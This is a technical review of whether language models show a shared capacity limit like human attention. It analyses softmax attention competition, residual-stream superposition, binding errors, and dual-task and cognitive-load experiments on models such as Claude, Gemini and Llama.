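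By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, a 24-layer model should manage a list of up to about 310 shuffles. If it had to divide its layers equally between two separate lists, each list would get 12 layers, and the limit for each would drop to about 55 shuffles. If both lists could use the same layers, the limit for each should stay near 310, provided that the model is wide enough. Their experiment used only one list at a time, so it didn't test these predictions. An experiment with two lists would need models of different widths, because a drop that disappeared in wider models would suggest a shortage of width.

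The two kinds of shortage may be hard to separate completely. An intermediate result stays in the residual stream until a later layer subtracts it. One building block in Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs divides small whole numbers in seven layers, and the seventh only resets used entries to zero. A model with width to spare can leave old results where they are. In a narrower model, a second task that fills the stream may force the model to use layers to clear space, leaving fewer for the first task.

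## What do tasks compete for inside one forward pass?

Two tasks can use the same layers without reducing each other's depth, but they may still compete for attention weight and for space in the residual stream. The weights in each attention head sum to 1, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. The residual stream has a fixed width, and at each position it has to hold everything the model has computed there.

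### How competitors reduce a token's weight

Suppose that one token carries the information a head needs, and that it scores Δ higher than each of n other tokens. The softmax gives it a weight of

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n) = 1 / (1 + n × e^−Δ)

If a token's attention score exceeds each competitor's by 5, the token receives 0.94 of the head's attention weight among 10 competitors, 0.60 among 100 and 0.13 among 1,000. To keep half of the weight against n competitors, it needs an advantage of ln n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 competitors and 11.5 for 100,000. A head can therefore still focus on one token in a long text if training has made the score differences large enough.

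A small attention weight isn't always harmful. The model can still use a value with a weight of 0.13 if the competing tokens' values mostly cancel out or point in directions that later layers don't use.

Two tasks compete for attention weight only if the same head has to serve both from the same position. Llama 2-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so each token has 1,024 separate units of attention weight, and a text of 1,000 tokens has about a million. If one head has to fetch a name for one task and a date for the other from the same position, and both score equally, each gets about half of the weight and the head outputs a blend of the two.

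### The First Drop of Ink

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how this competition affects accuracy. They tested four language models, with 1 to 80 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Each prompt contained a question, a "gold" passage with the answer, and enough other passages to fill between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. Some of these were hard distractors, Wikipedia passages on the question's topic that didn't contain the answer. The rest were repetitive filler or random Wikipedia passages. The researchers kept the length fixed and varied the proportion p of hard distractors from 0 to 100%.

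At 128,000 tokens, the first few hard distractors usually did the most damage. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 87% of the time when the other passages were all filler, 72.5% when a tenth of them were hard distractors, and 62% when all of them were. So 58% of the loss came within the first 10% of hard distractors, where a linear decline would give 10%. (Gao and colleagues' text attributes this figure to Qwen2.5-7B, but according to their own table that model's figure is 63%.)

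They explain the shape of the curve with the softmax:

weight on the gold passage = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the distractors' total attention weight relative to the gold passage if all of them are easy, and b is the same quantity if all of them are hard. The question and the instructions contribute c. Hard distractors score higher than easy ones, so b is larger than a. Equal increases in p add equal amounts to the denominator, but adding 8 to a denominator of 1.2 reduces the fraction much more than adding 8 to a denominator of 77. The curve is therefore convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening out.

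To check that hard distractors score higher than filler, Gao and colleagues looked at the 1 to 2% of heads that do most of the retrieving. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gold passage scored about 7 to 10 higher than filler but only 2 to 3 higher than hard distractors. On average, hard distractors scored 5.83 higher than filler, so one token in a hard distractor drew as much attention as e^5.83, or about 340, tokens of filler.

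The table below compares the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B with weights calculated from the formula. The calculation assumes margins of 8.5 and 2.5, a gold passage of 125 tokens and c = 0. (It divides a and b by the length of the gold passage, a step that is missing from Gao and colleagues' derivation.)

| Hard distractors | Calculated weight on the gold passage | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 87% |
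| 1% | 0.49 | 85.5% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 72.5% |
| 100% | 0.01 | 62% |

At 128,000 tokens, accuracy starts to fall almost as soon as distractors are added. If there were a pool with spare capacity, accuracy would stay level until the distractors used up the reserve, and only then fall.

At 4,000 tokens, however, there is a level stretch. Llama-3.1-8B's score stayed at about 90% until a fifth of the passages were hard distractors, and dropped to 85% when two fifths were. Running out of spare capacity could explain this pattern, but so could the softmax. With the same margins, the gold passage at this length would still have about 65% of the attention weight at one fifth, which may be enough to find the answer. A level stretch is therefore weak evidence of spare capacity.

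The formula doesn't fully explain accuracy, though. Once hard distractors dominate the denominator, cutting the text to a quarter of its length should help about as much as cutting the proportion of hard distractors to a quarter. This is roughly true for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy rose 9 points when the text shrank from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens with 20% hard distractors, and 8 points when hard distractors fell from 80% to 20% at 128,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same changes raised accuracy by 24.5 and 3.5 points, so length must also hurt that model in some other way.

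Gao and colleagues also tried to counter the effect of distractors by dividing all attention scores by 0.9, which widens the gaps between them and should shift weight to the gold passage. But accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They suggest that the rest of the model had adapted to the original scores during training. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that a larger share of attention does not guarantee a better answer.

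### A load effect with nothing exhausted

The softmax can also imitate the main finding of Lavie's load theory, that distractors matter less when there are more relevant items. Suppose that every relevant item scores 2 higher than a distractor. The distractor's weight is

- 1 / (e² + 1) = 0.119 beside one relevant item
- 1 / (6e² + 1) = 0.022 beside six.

These scores are invented, but they show that a distractor's influence can fall fivefold without any capacity running out. The head distributes exactly one unit of weight in both cases. There is also no threshold like the one Lavie and Cox found between four and six letters, since the distractor's weight has already fallen to 0.033 with four relevant items.

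The effect is closer to Tsal and Benoni's dilution, which requires only that other items are present. If five of the six items are neutral and score no higher than the distractor, the distractor's weight is still only 0.075. Relevant items reduce that weight more because they score higher. Logan's normalization account of human attention works in much the same way.

When the task gets harder but the text stays the same, softmax attention can increase distraction, whereas load theory predicts less. If a harder question reduces the relevant passage's score advantage over the distractor from 2 to 1, the distractor's weight rises from 0.119 to 0.269. If a harder question about the same text made a language model less distractible, crowding could not explain the change.

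### Failures after attention has found the right item

A model can also fail when the right token gets most of the attention weight. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) studies the N-back task, in which a person or model goes through a series of items and says whether each one matches the item N places earlier. Both people and language models get worse as N increases, and they often wrongly report a match when the matching item is at a neighboring position instead.

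Gong compared two explanations for missed matches in 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Attention might be too imprecise to single out the right item, or it might find the right item while the content of other items corrupts the decision. In most of the misses, the heads responsible for the task did attend to the right item. Imprecise attention was the limit only in tiny single-layer transformers, and adding a second layer removed it. So at least on this task, the larger problem is interference between items.

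### Room in the residual stream

Such interference is likely, because a model stores far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. A feature is any property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". In the simplest account, each feature has a direction, and the vector at a position is the sum of the directions of the features active there. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks do this when features are rarely active. One network stored five features in two dimensions by arranging their directions as a pentagon.

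The price is noise. To read a feature, a later layer can take the dot product of the stream with the feature's direction. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it out, the result is the feature's own value plus a contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. The size of this noise is easy to estimate for random directions:

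1. In d dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is zero on average and typically about 1/√d. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64.
2. If k other features are active with a strength of 1, their contributions are as often negative as positive, so the total grows with √k and not with k.
3. The noise is therefore about √(k/d).

Compared with a signal of 1, the noise is 0.16 with 100 active features and 0.49 with 1,000. If the model treats a feature as present when the reading exceeds 0.5, it mistakes an absent feature for a present one 0.07% of the time with 100 active features and 16% of the time with 1,000. Each additional feature makes all the readings slightly less reliable, so there is no point at which the stream is full.

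Even the best arrangement of 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions reduces the average squared overlap by only about 4% compared with random directions, according to a bound given by Shi and colleagues. But the arrangement also determines which features overlap. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), features that often occur together tend to overlap less in small networks than features that rarely occur together.

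Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features that share a single dimension. One adds 1 to the stream and the other subtracts 1, so a positive number indicates the first feature and a negative number the second. The scheme fails only when both are active, because they cancel out and the model detects neither. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, this happens once in 10,000 inputs. Two tasks that each needed one of these features would fail when combined, even though the stream had room for hundreds of other features.

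The amount of room also depends on how the model reads the stream. A single linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows roughly with k². More elaborate decoding can work with a width roughly proportional to k. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers call capacity, and one of them resembles a fixed budget. It measures the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself, and the sum of these fractions can't exceed the width. However, training sets each feature's share, which is then the same for every input.

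This room, like attention weight, is separate at every position. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Formalizing the Binding Problem* by showing an image-processing transformer 18 colored shapes from 64 possible combinations. They estimated how much information the model's vectors contained about which ones were present. The single vector that summarizes the image contained 48.5% of this information, while the vectors for all the patches together contained 92.2%.

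Strictly speaking, even the summary vector had enough room, because the complete information came to only about 40 bits, which would fit into three 16-bit numbers. Training had not put all of it there, at least not in a form that the researchers' probes could read. The probes also can't establish whether the model uses the information.

### How much one layer can bring to one position

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on assumptions about features. Suppose a text names the mother of each of n people, then gives each mother's profession, and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. If n is large enough, a one-layer transformer can't answer all such questions correctly.

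The proof models the layer as a conversation among three people. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has only the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

1. The output of an attention head at Xavier's position is a sum over all the tokens divided by another sum over all the tokens. Faye can add up the part that comes from her tokens and send Xavier the totals, which are one vector of length m and one number for each head.
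2. With H heads and r bits per number, her message has H(m + 1)r bits.
3. Faye doesn't know who John's mother is, so her message has to allow Xavier to look up anyone's profession. With n possible professions there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits.
4. If the message is shorter than that, at least two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier will sometimes give the wrong answer.

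A layer of Llama 2-7B has 32 heads with vectors of length 128. At 16 bits per number, Faye's message is 66,048 bits long, which is too short for lists of more than about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people and randomly chosen lists, a single layer of this size would get at least 17% of the questions wrong.

Width is scarce in this example only because the model has a single layer and can't take a second step. With two layers, the first can retrieve the fact that John's mother is Helen, and the second can look up Helen's profession. Identifying one profession among 10,000 takes about 13 bits, a tiny fraction of what a layer can deliver. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to more layers with longer chains of lookups, treating each layer as one round of communication.

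Two lookups at the same position have to share the 66,048 bits, but thousands of lookups would fit once the model has identified what to look up. This bound is therefore unlikely to explain why a model mixes up a handful of facts.

### Which color belongs to which shape?

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, often mix up which features belong to which object. An image of a red square and a green circle has the same colors and shapes as an image of a green square and a red circle, so telling them apart requires keeping track of which color goes with which shape. This is known as the binding problem. People also make this kind of error. When they have to judge a scene with a red square and a green circle at a glance, they sometimes report seeing a red circle.

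Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, found similar errors in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two other leading models of the time. The models always detected a green circle among red ones, even with 50 distractors. But when they had to find a green L among red L's and green T's, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number of objects grew.

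The number of objects alone can't explain this difference. A defender of pools could reply that the second search needs more capacity, as psychologists have long assumed for people. The counting results are harder to explain this way. Models counted objects best when every object had a different color and shape, and worst when all were identical. A more varied scene contains more information, so one would expect it to use more of a pool. Campbell and colleagues argue that objects with distinct features interfere less because their representations overlap less.

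They also asked the models to describe scenes of about ten objects. Errors increased with the number of trios such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which can lead a model to report a yellow X that isn't there. Splitting a scene into separate images helped. For instance, GPT-4V's accuracy in reporting all the features rose from 85% to 100%. But errors also increased with the number of objects, as a general capacity limit would predict. The prompts also told the models to describe the objects before answering, so each answer took many forward passes and the experiments can't locate the errors in any one of them.

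In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked inside three smaller, open models with widths from 3,584 to 4,096. They used images of single objects to find a direction for each combination of color and shape, then tested whether the overlap between these directions predicts errors in crowded scenes. The models were less accurate when the target's direction overlapped more with that of the most similar distractor, with correlations of −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent.

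The measure of overlap is independent of the errors, as a fair test of interference requires. But the correlations are between averages over groups of trials, so they look stronger than they would for single trials. The scenes also contained 2 to 40 objects, and a scene with more distractors is more likely to include a very similar one. Part of the apparent effect of overlap could therefore come from the number of objects.

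*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a model trained to search a scene of 50 letters. One answers in a single forward pass, and the other first writes down the position, color and shape of one letter after another. Both were almost perfect on scenes with one target, like those in training. On scenes with several targets, which should be easier, only the second version still did well. In a counting task, the first version's accuracy fell to zero when there were more objects than in training. A lack of capacity can't explain why a model fails at an easier search. The researchers conclude that the first version had learned statistical shortcuts rather than how to search.

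*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. CLIP's vectors contain information about the objects, but CLIP combines their features in a way that is too complex to generalize well. Small transformers trained on sufficiently varied scenes learned a simpler way to combine features, which also worked for new combinations.

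### Binding in text

To answer "Who loves pie?" after reading that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, a language model has to bind each name to the right food. It can do this using the matching pair's position in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that this method becomes imprecise in the middle of longer lists. With 20 groups of items, it accounted for only about 20% of one model's behavior in middle positions. The models compensated with two other methods, one that uses the word "pie" to find Ann and one that points directly to the answer. A model can therefore still answer correctly when a long list makes one method unreliable.

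Training seems to affect how many pairs a model can bind at least as much as room does. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used lists of assignments to test whether larger models, which have more room, hold more pairs. Among models with up to three billion parameters, the number of pairs at which recall had fallen halfway to chance grew with the number of parameters to the power of 0.82, so doubling a model's size increased that number by about 77%. But in a separate test that included larger models, members of the Pythia family reached this point at three to six pairs, with no steady improvement from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-3B, which is newer and much smaller than the largest Pythia model, was at the test's maximum of 24.

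*Unable to Forget* (2025) argues for a single finite capacity because accuracy declines in similar ways under different kinds of load. But interference could also produce similar declines, since adding items and updating the same item more times both add competitors.

### Is either quantity a pool?

Neither attention weight nor room in the stream fully meets the four conditions for a pool in Kahneman's sense.

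| Condition | Attention weight | Room in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Common supply | No, each head has its own at each position | Yes, within one position |
| Rivalry | Yes | Partly, where directions overlap |
| Allocation | Yes, it changes with every input | Mostly fixed in training |
| Demand that outruns supply | No | Yes, but gradually |

The attention weight of all the heads in a layer would form a single pool only if any task could use any head. If only 1 to 2% of heads do most of the retrieving, a model with 1,024 heads has about 10 to 20 retrieval heads, and the other heads can't substitute for them when they are in use. Competition between tasks for the same retrieval head is therefore structural interference.

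Room in the residual stream is closer to something tasks compete for, because every task the model handles at a position uses the same dimensions. The model can even allocate some of this room while it runs, by writing an important feature more strongly. With 100 active features, if an earlier layer writes one at a strength of 5 instead of 1, that feature becomes easy to read and the noise for the others rises only from about 0.16 to 0.17.

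Demand on the residual stream depends on how many features must be active at once, not on how difficult the task is. Tracking five cups through 1,000 shuffles takes many steps, but a model that works through the list in order needs to keep only one arrangement at a time. Remembering the colors of 200 objects takes no reasoning, but it could fill the stream with far more features if the model had to hold them all at one position.

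## Do language models behave as if a pool had run out?

Even if no single quantity inside a forward pass is a pool, a whole model could still behave as if it had one, because many small conflicts inside it might add up. Four tests can separate an exhausted pool from other reasons for a wrong answer:

1. A second task does more harm than an equally long piece of text that asks for nothing. Otherwise the extra text is enough to explain the harm.
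2. A second task also harms tasks that have little in common with it. If it harms only similar ones, the tasks probably clash over a particular mechanism.
3. Performance stays level while there is capacity to spare and falls once there is none.
4. Different kinds of load add up in one measure, so that two moderate loads of different kinds can together exceed the limit.

Many researchers who look for such a limit in language models start from cognitive load theory, which John Sweller proposed in 1988. Educators use the theory to explain why people learn little from badly designed lessons. It distinguishes three loads on working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, extraneous load comes from how a lesson presents it, and germane load is the effort of building an understanding of it. Because working memory is limited, a confusing layout leaves less of it for the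 material.

Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a formula for transformers. Overload occurs when

relevant tokens + irrelevant tokens > W

where W is the model's working memory capacity, and beyond that point performance should drop sharply. The formula thus predicts both a threshold and loads that add up. Adapala also lists criticisms of the theory within psychology: there is no reliable scale for telling the loads apart, they may not simply add up, and researchers can use the theory to explain almost any result after the fact.

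### An abrupt limit on counting

The sharpest limit so far comes from a simple counting task. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave models a string of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were. They lengthened the string step by step to find the length up to which a model usually gives the exact number. Across 205 models, the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. From the earliest group of models to the latest, the median limit rose only 1.6-fold, while the length of text that models accept grew about 80-fold.

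Accuracy stays close to 100% until just before the limit. It then typically falls from above 80% to below 20% over a range one-tenth the size of the limit, or about five items for a model with a limit of 50.

Steadily growing error would not produce such an abrupt fall. Suppose a model's internal estimate of the count has a random error that follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation proportional to the length of the string. The model gives the right number whenever the error is less than half an item. This happens 80% of the time when the standard deviation is 0.39 items and 20% of the time when it is 1.97, so the string would have to become five times as long for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%.

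A pool that runs out could explain the sudden drop in performance, but so could any mechanism with a limited range. For example, a five-digit odometer returns to zero after 99,999 kilometers, regardless of what else the car is doing.

The details of the counting results suggest something closer to the odometer. One leading model counts letters up to 89 when commas separate them but only up to 19 when section signs do. Models do largely keep their ranking when the symbols change, so part of the limit belongs to the model. But a shortage of processing should become less severe when a model can process more, and for counting it usually does not. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with chain of thought switched on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, and the median change in the counting limit was zero. (Individual models varied. Seven gained more than half of their limit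 and two lost more than a third.)

The same models can complete much longer tasks if the steps have names. Claude Sonnet 5, whose counting limit is 89, can follow a chain of about 300 links of the form "river points to lamp". According to Dai and Fan, this is because a written note such as "lamp" shows where in the text to continue, whereas "40 so far" does not show which of the identical letters comes next.

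They also looked inside six open models. Beyond the limit, the early layers still contained a weakened signal that rose with the true count, but at the last layer the signal fell as the count rose. Some of the information therefore remained in the early layers but did not reach the answer, much as Gong found for the N-back task.

### Counting while doing something else

If counting draws on a shared pool, a second task should lower the counting limit. To test this, Dai and Fan put another task before the letters and asked for both answers. In one task, the model had to follow a chain of pointers. In two others, it had to apply a rule to a row or a grid of digits and report how often a certain digit appeared in the result. The row or grid was 60% of the size the model could handle when given only that task. The controls were a grid with its answer printed in the prompt and an encyclopedia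 passage with an easy question about it.

They ran each condition five times in two models. The table gives the average counting limit as a share of the limit when counting was the only task.

| Task before the letters | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Control: grid with the answer printed | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Control: passage with an easy question | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Chain of pointers | 0.67 | 0.93 |
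| Rule applied to a row | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Rule applied to a grid | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The pointer chain clearly lowered Claude's limit more than equally long text did, since all five runs ended between 62 and 64 letters. The grid rule seems to have lowered Gemini's limit, but its results varied so much between runs that the difference from equally long text could be chance. Dai and Fan conclude that the evidence "does not distinguish a shared resource from other forms of dual-task interference".

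Dual-task results from single runs can be misleading. In a first attempt with single runs, the row rule lowered the limit by 36% in Gemini and 28% in Claude. With five runs per condition, neither model did worse with the rule than with the controls.

The pattern in Claude is also hard to reconcile with a single pool. Claude followed the pointer chain correctly every time but got the grid wrong in 35% of trials, so the grid was presumably more demanding. Yet the grid impaired counting no more than the controls did. Kahneman's allocation policy would allow Claude to prioritize the count over the grid, but it is unclear why Claude would not then have prioritized the count over the pointer chain too.

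Controls for length are essential. When Dai and Fan ran the experiment on an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, the controls alone cut the counting limit to 0.56 and 0.52 of its usual value. Without these controls, researchers might have mistaken this drop for the effect of a second task.

### Sums and sentences

Researchers had earlier tested the working memory of ChatGPT and other models with the N-back task, which Wayne Kirchner introduced for people in 1958. The test makes a single task steadily harder, so it can show a limit on that task but not whether other tasks share the limit.

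Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, combined two tasks that have little in common. They mixed sums into sentences, producing strings such as "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the =", and asked questions such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" Some sentences described plausible events and others absurd ones, such as a cocktail blending a bartender. People under high load are more likely to read an absurd sentence as if it made sense. If models do the same, the gap in accuracy between plausible and absurd sentences should widen when the models also have to solve the sums.

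The control condition used the same jumbled text but included an instruction to ignore the sums. Compared with this control, solving the sums widened the gap in GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, although the last two still answered nearly every question correctly. Solving the sums generally made no significant difference in GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3, so the jumbled text was enough to cause the harm in these models.

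Emura and Sugawara conclude that the second task depletes resources for understanding the sentence. Their control keeps the prompt about the same length, but it may not match what the model writes. In the dual task, a model solves the sums before it answers the question, so the digits it writes can come between the sentence and the answer. The three affected models made most of their errors with 30-digit numbers, which also require writing the most digits. A better control would have the model copy the numbers without adding them.

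Emura and Sugawara also tested people, but the comparison is weak. After screening, 14 of the 33 participants remained, and the researchers considered this group too small for statistical tests. The gap was 6.4 percentage points when participants solved the sums, 3.5 when they ignored the sums and 2.5 when there were none.

### Do all second tasks do harm?

In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) tested three secondary tasks on five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The main problems were arithmetic word problems, chains of events in which the model had to connect the last event with the first, and analogies with a hidden rule. The table shows average accuracy.

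| Main problem | No second task | Remember three words | Count the word "the" | Multiply two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Chains of events | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Second tasks lowered accuracy in eight of the nine combinations, including ones with little obvious overlap, such as multiplying numbers and following a chain of events. This is some evidence of general interference between tasks. However, Gupta and colleagues did not include a control instruction of equal length that required no second task, and each second task also required an extra entry in the answer. The averages also combine very different results. Llama 3.1-8B solved 58.5% of the arithmetic problems without a second task, but 70% while multiplying and 73% while remembering words, and a pool can't explain why an added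 task would improve accuracy.

Whether multiplying impairs performance more on hard problems than on easy ones depends on the scale. It lowered accuracy by 6.4 points on analogies, the harder problems, and by 2.9 points on chains of events, as one would expect if hard problems leave less capacity unused. But it also doubled the error rate on chains of events, from 2.8% to 5.7%, and raised the error rate on analogies by only about an eighth. Navon identified the same difficulty in experiments on people.

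A single pool predicts a fixed order of disruptiveness, and the order of remembering words and counting is fairly consistent. On average, remembering words hurt arithmetic less than counting did, and it also hurt analogies less in each of the four models other than Qwen3-4B. The averages seem to violate the fixed order, with remembering words the least harmful task for arithmetic and the most harmful for analogies, but Qwen3-4B alone is responsible for the result on analogies.

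Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models on legal contracts and scientific papers. They added a task without changing the documents, so the input was nearly the same length in every condition. On contracts, summarizing the irrelevant passages lowered the average score by about 3 points out of 100, and answering questions about them lowered it by about 12. On scientific papers, the drops were about 2 and 8 points. Answering several questions resembles the main task much more than summarizing does, so interference fits this difference well. To explain it by a limited pool, one would have to show that answering the questions also demands more capacity than summarizing.

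### Where does the harm begin?

If two tasks share a pool, we should be able to predict how much adding the second reduces performance on the first. Suppose that Gemini 3.7 Flash uses its whole pool when it counts as many letters as it can, and that the amount it needs grows in proportion to the number of letters. A grid that takes 30% of the pool would then leave enough to count 70% as many letters. The table compares this prediction with single runs in which Dai and Fan varied the size of the grid.

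| Size of the grid, relative to the limit for grids alone | Predicted counting limit | Measured counting limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| 120% | 0 | 0.76 |

Most of the measured loss had occurred by 60%, and doubling the grid from there made almost no difference. Single runs are noisy, but the noise is probably too small to turn 0 into 0.76. The sizes may be misleading, though, because Gemini solved 96% of the largest grids, which should have been beyond its limit.

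A defender of the pool theory could reply that the model works through the grid before it reaches the letters, so the two tasks never draw on the pool at the same time. This is quite plausible for a transformer, since every token gets its own pass through the layers. But if the tasks don't overlap, they don't compete for capacity, and the remaining drop in performance needs another explanation.

Adapala designed the benchmark to find the point at which models become overloaded. It interleaves multi-step questions with irrelevant passages, which make up 20, 50 or 80% of the text. A control condition uses neutral filler to make the prompt equally long.

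Only one of the five models gave clear results. Three scored zero in every condition, even without irrelevant passages, so their results can't show any effect of load. Adapala's abstract mentions only two of these three. One of them was Llama-3-70B, and a score of exactly zero from a model that large may mean there was a problem with the scoring or the answer format. GPT-4o often stopped before giving a final answer. The remaining model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was right 85% of the time with no added text, 82% with neutral filler, and 82, 78 and 72% with increasing amounts of irrelevant passages. Adapala reports that accuracy fell by 0.3 points for each percentage point of irrelevant text, nearly twice the drop these averages imply.

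Two features of the result conflict with Adapala's formula. The formula predicts a sharp drop in accuracy, but accuracy declined gradually, which would fit only if thresholds differed between questions. Neutral filler also did little harm, although it is as irrelevant to the question as the interleaved passages and counts as much toward W. Interleaved passages that resemble the relevant ones may instead do harm by attracting attention weight, as hard distractors did in *The First Drop of Ink*.

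Gupta and colleagues added more problems to the prompt but asked about only one. Accuracy on analogies fell gradually, from 75.5% with no other problems to 51% with four and 38% with 19. Accuracy on chains of events stayed between 91 and 96% with up to 19 other problems, then fell to 79% with 49. Each additional analogy introduces another rule that might apply, whereas most other chains can be ignored because they concern different things. This difference could explain why accuracy on chains fell later, although the delay also looks like spare capacity running out.

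### Do different loads add up?

The experiment best suited to this question did not settle it. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested 22 reasoning models on puzzles that describe several people and then change their attributes one statement at a time. A typical statement is "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music." At the end, the model has to give one attribute of one person.

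They independently varied the difficulty (the number of people and attributes, from 1 to 10), the number of statements (from 20 to 250), and the share of statements that affected the person in question (from 5 to 95%). They treated these as counterparts of intrinsic, germane and extraneous load.

The number of statements affected accuracy most. GPT-5 solved 100% of puzzles with 20 statements and 76% with 250, and o3 was the only other model still above 50% at that length. Some failures occurred because Kaiser and colleagues capped the prompt and response together at about 32,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded this cap in 268 of the 350 longest puzzles.

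Unexpectedly, most models did worst when 25 to 50% of the statements were relevant and better at either extreme. GPT-5 did best, at 97%, when only 5% were relevant, the condition with the most distractors. Part of the reason may be that this condition also has the fewest changes to track. With 100 statements, the person changes five times when 5% are relevant and 95 times when 95% are. Removing distractors therefore adds relevant steps, which may offset the benefit of having fewer distractors.

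Kaiser and colleagues then fitted a formula to each model's results:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + a × difficulty + b × log₁₀(statements) + an effect of the share of relevant statements

For GPT-5, a is −0.39 and b is −5.11. Doubling the number of statements therefore lowers the log-odds by 1.54, as much as raising the difficulty by about four steps. If both loads drew on a single pool, there would have to be some equivalence like this between them. But the formula adds the loads by assumption, so fitting it doesn't test whether they add up. Kaiser and colleagues leave interactions between the loads to future work, though their data cover 140 combinations and should be enough to show them. They also caution that "cognitive load" in a language model means computational constraints such as bottlenecks in its representations, not a biological working memory.

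Gupta and colleagues looked for a common measure inside the model. Their benchmark has five factors that leave the problem and its answer unchanged:

- the number of other problems in the prompt
- how similar these are to the target problem
- a second task
- the order of the statements
- references that the model has to work out, such as "the latter" in place of a name.

Shuffling together statements from different problems had one of the largest effects. It lowered accuracy from 89.5 to 55.1% in arithmetic, from 97.9 to 83.7% on chains of events and from 49.7 to 18.5% on analogies, though it added no words and no second task. The transformer's design suggests a more specific explanation than extraneous load. No position can use information from later ones, so when a statement comes before the one it depends on, the model can't connect them until later in the text.

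The researchers then trained a small classifier for each model to recognize the more demanding version of a prompt from 30 features of the model's internal activity. They used the classifier's output as a load score and measured its quality by AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen high-load prompt above a randomly chosen low-load one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

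The score worked well for factors included in its training, with an average AUC of 0.930. For factors left out of training, the average was 0.650. The score still detected a larger number of problems (0.989) and, less reliably, shuffled order (0.754), but it was slightly worse than chance for second tasks (0.458). Four pairs of examples were enough to raise the average for new factors to 0.850. Each factor therefore seems to affect the model in its own recognizable way. For example, adding problems made the model's internal representation change more from layer to layer, while adding a second task made it change slightly less.

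The score also hardly changed with difficulty. Harder versions of the problems lowered accuracy by 16.9 points on arithmetic and 56.6 points on analogies, but they moved the score by only 6% of the usual gap between low- and high-load prompts, upward for arithmetic and downward for analogies.

Gupta and colleagues regard this as a strength, because they wanted to measure presentation separately from difficulty. But it is evidence against a single pool, since a difficult problem and a confusing presentation should both draw on it. The evidence is not decisive, because the two prompts in each training pair contained the same problem, so training didn't require the classifier to detect difficulty. A classifier trained on both difficulty and presentation might detect something they share.

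Reducing the load score also did little to improve answers. The researchers shifted the activity of two Qwen models toward lower load while the models processed contracts and scientific papers. Answer scores rose by an average of 0.42 points out of 100, whereas shifts in a random direction lowered them by 0.03.

### Does a harder task shut out distractors?

Lavie's theory predicts that a distractor will have less influence when the task is more demanding, which is a more distinctive prediction than any examined in these tests. A brief search of preprints found no direct test of it in a language or vision-language model, although a wider search might find one.

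The closest experiment is in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026). It resembles a well-known study in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc on medical images of the chest and asked four models to count the pairs of ribs. When counting, GPT-4o never mentioned the star, although it nearly always did when asked to describe everything in the image. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the star in 54% of cases when counting.

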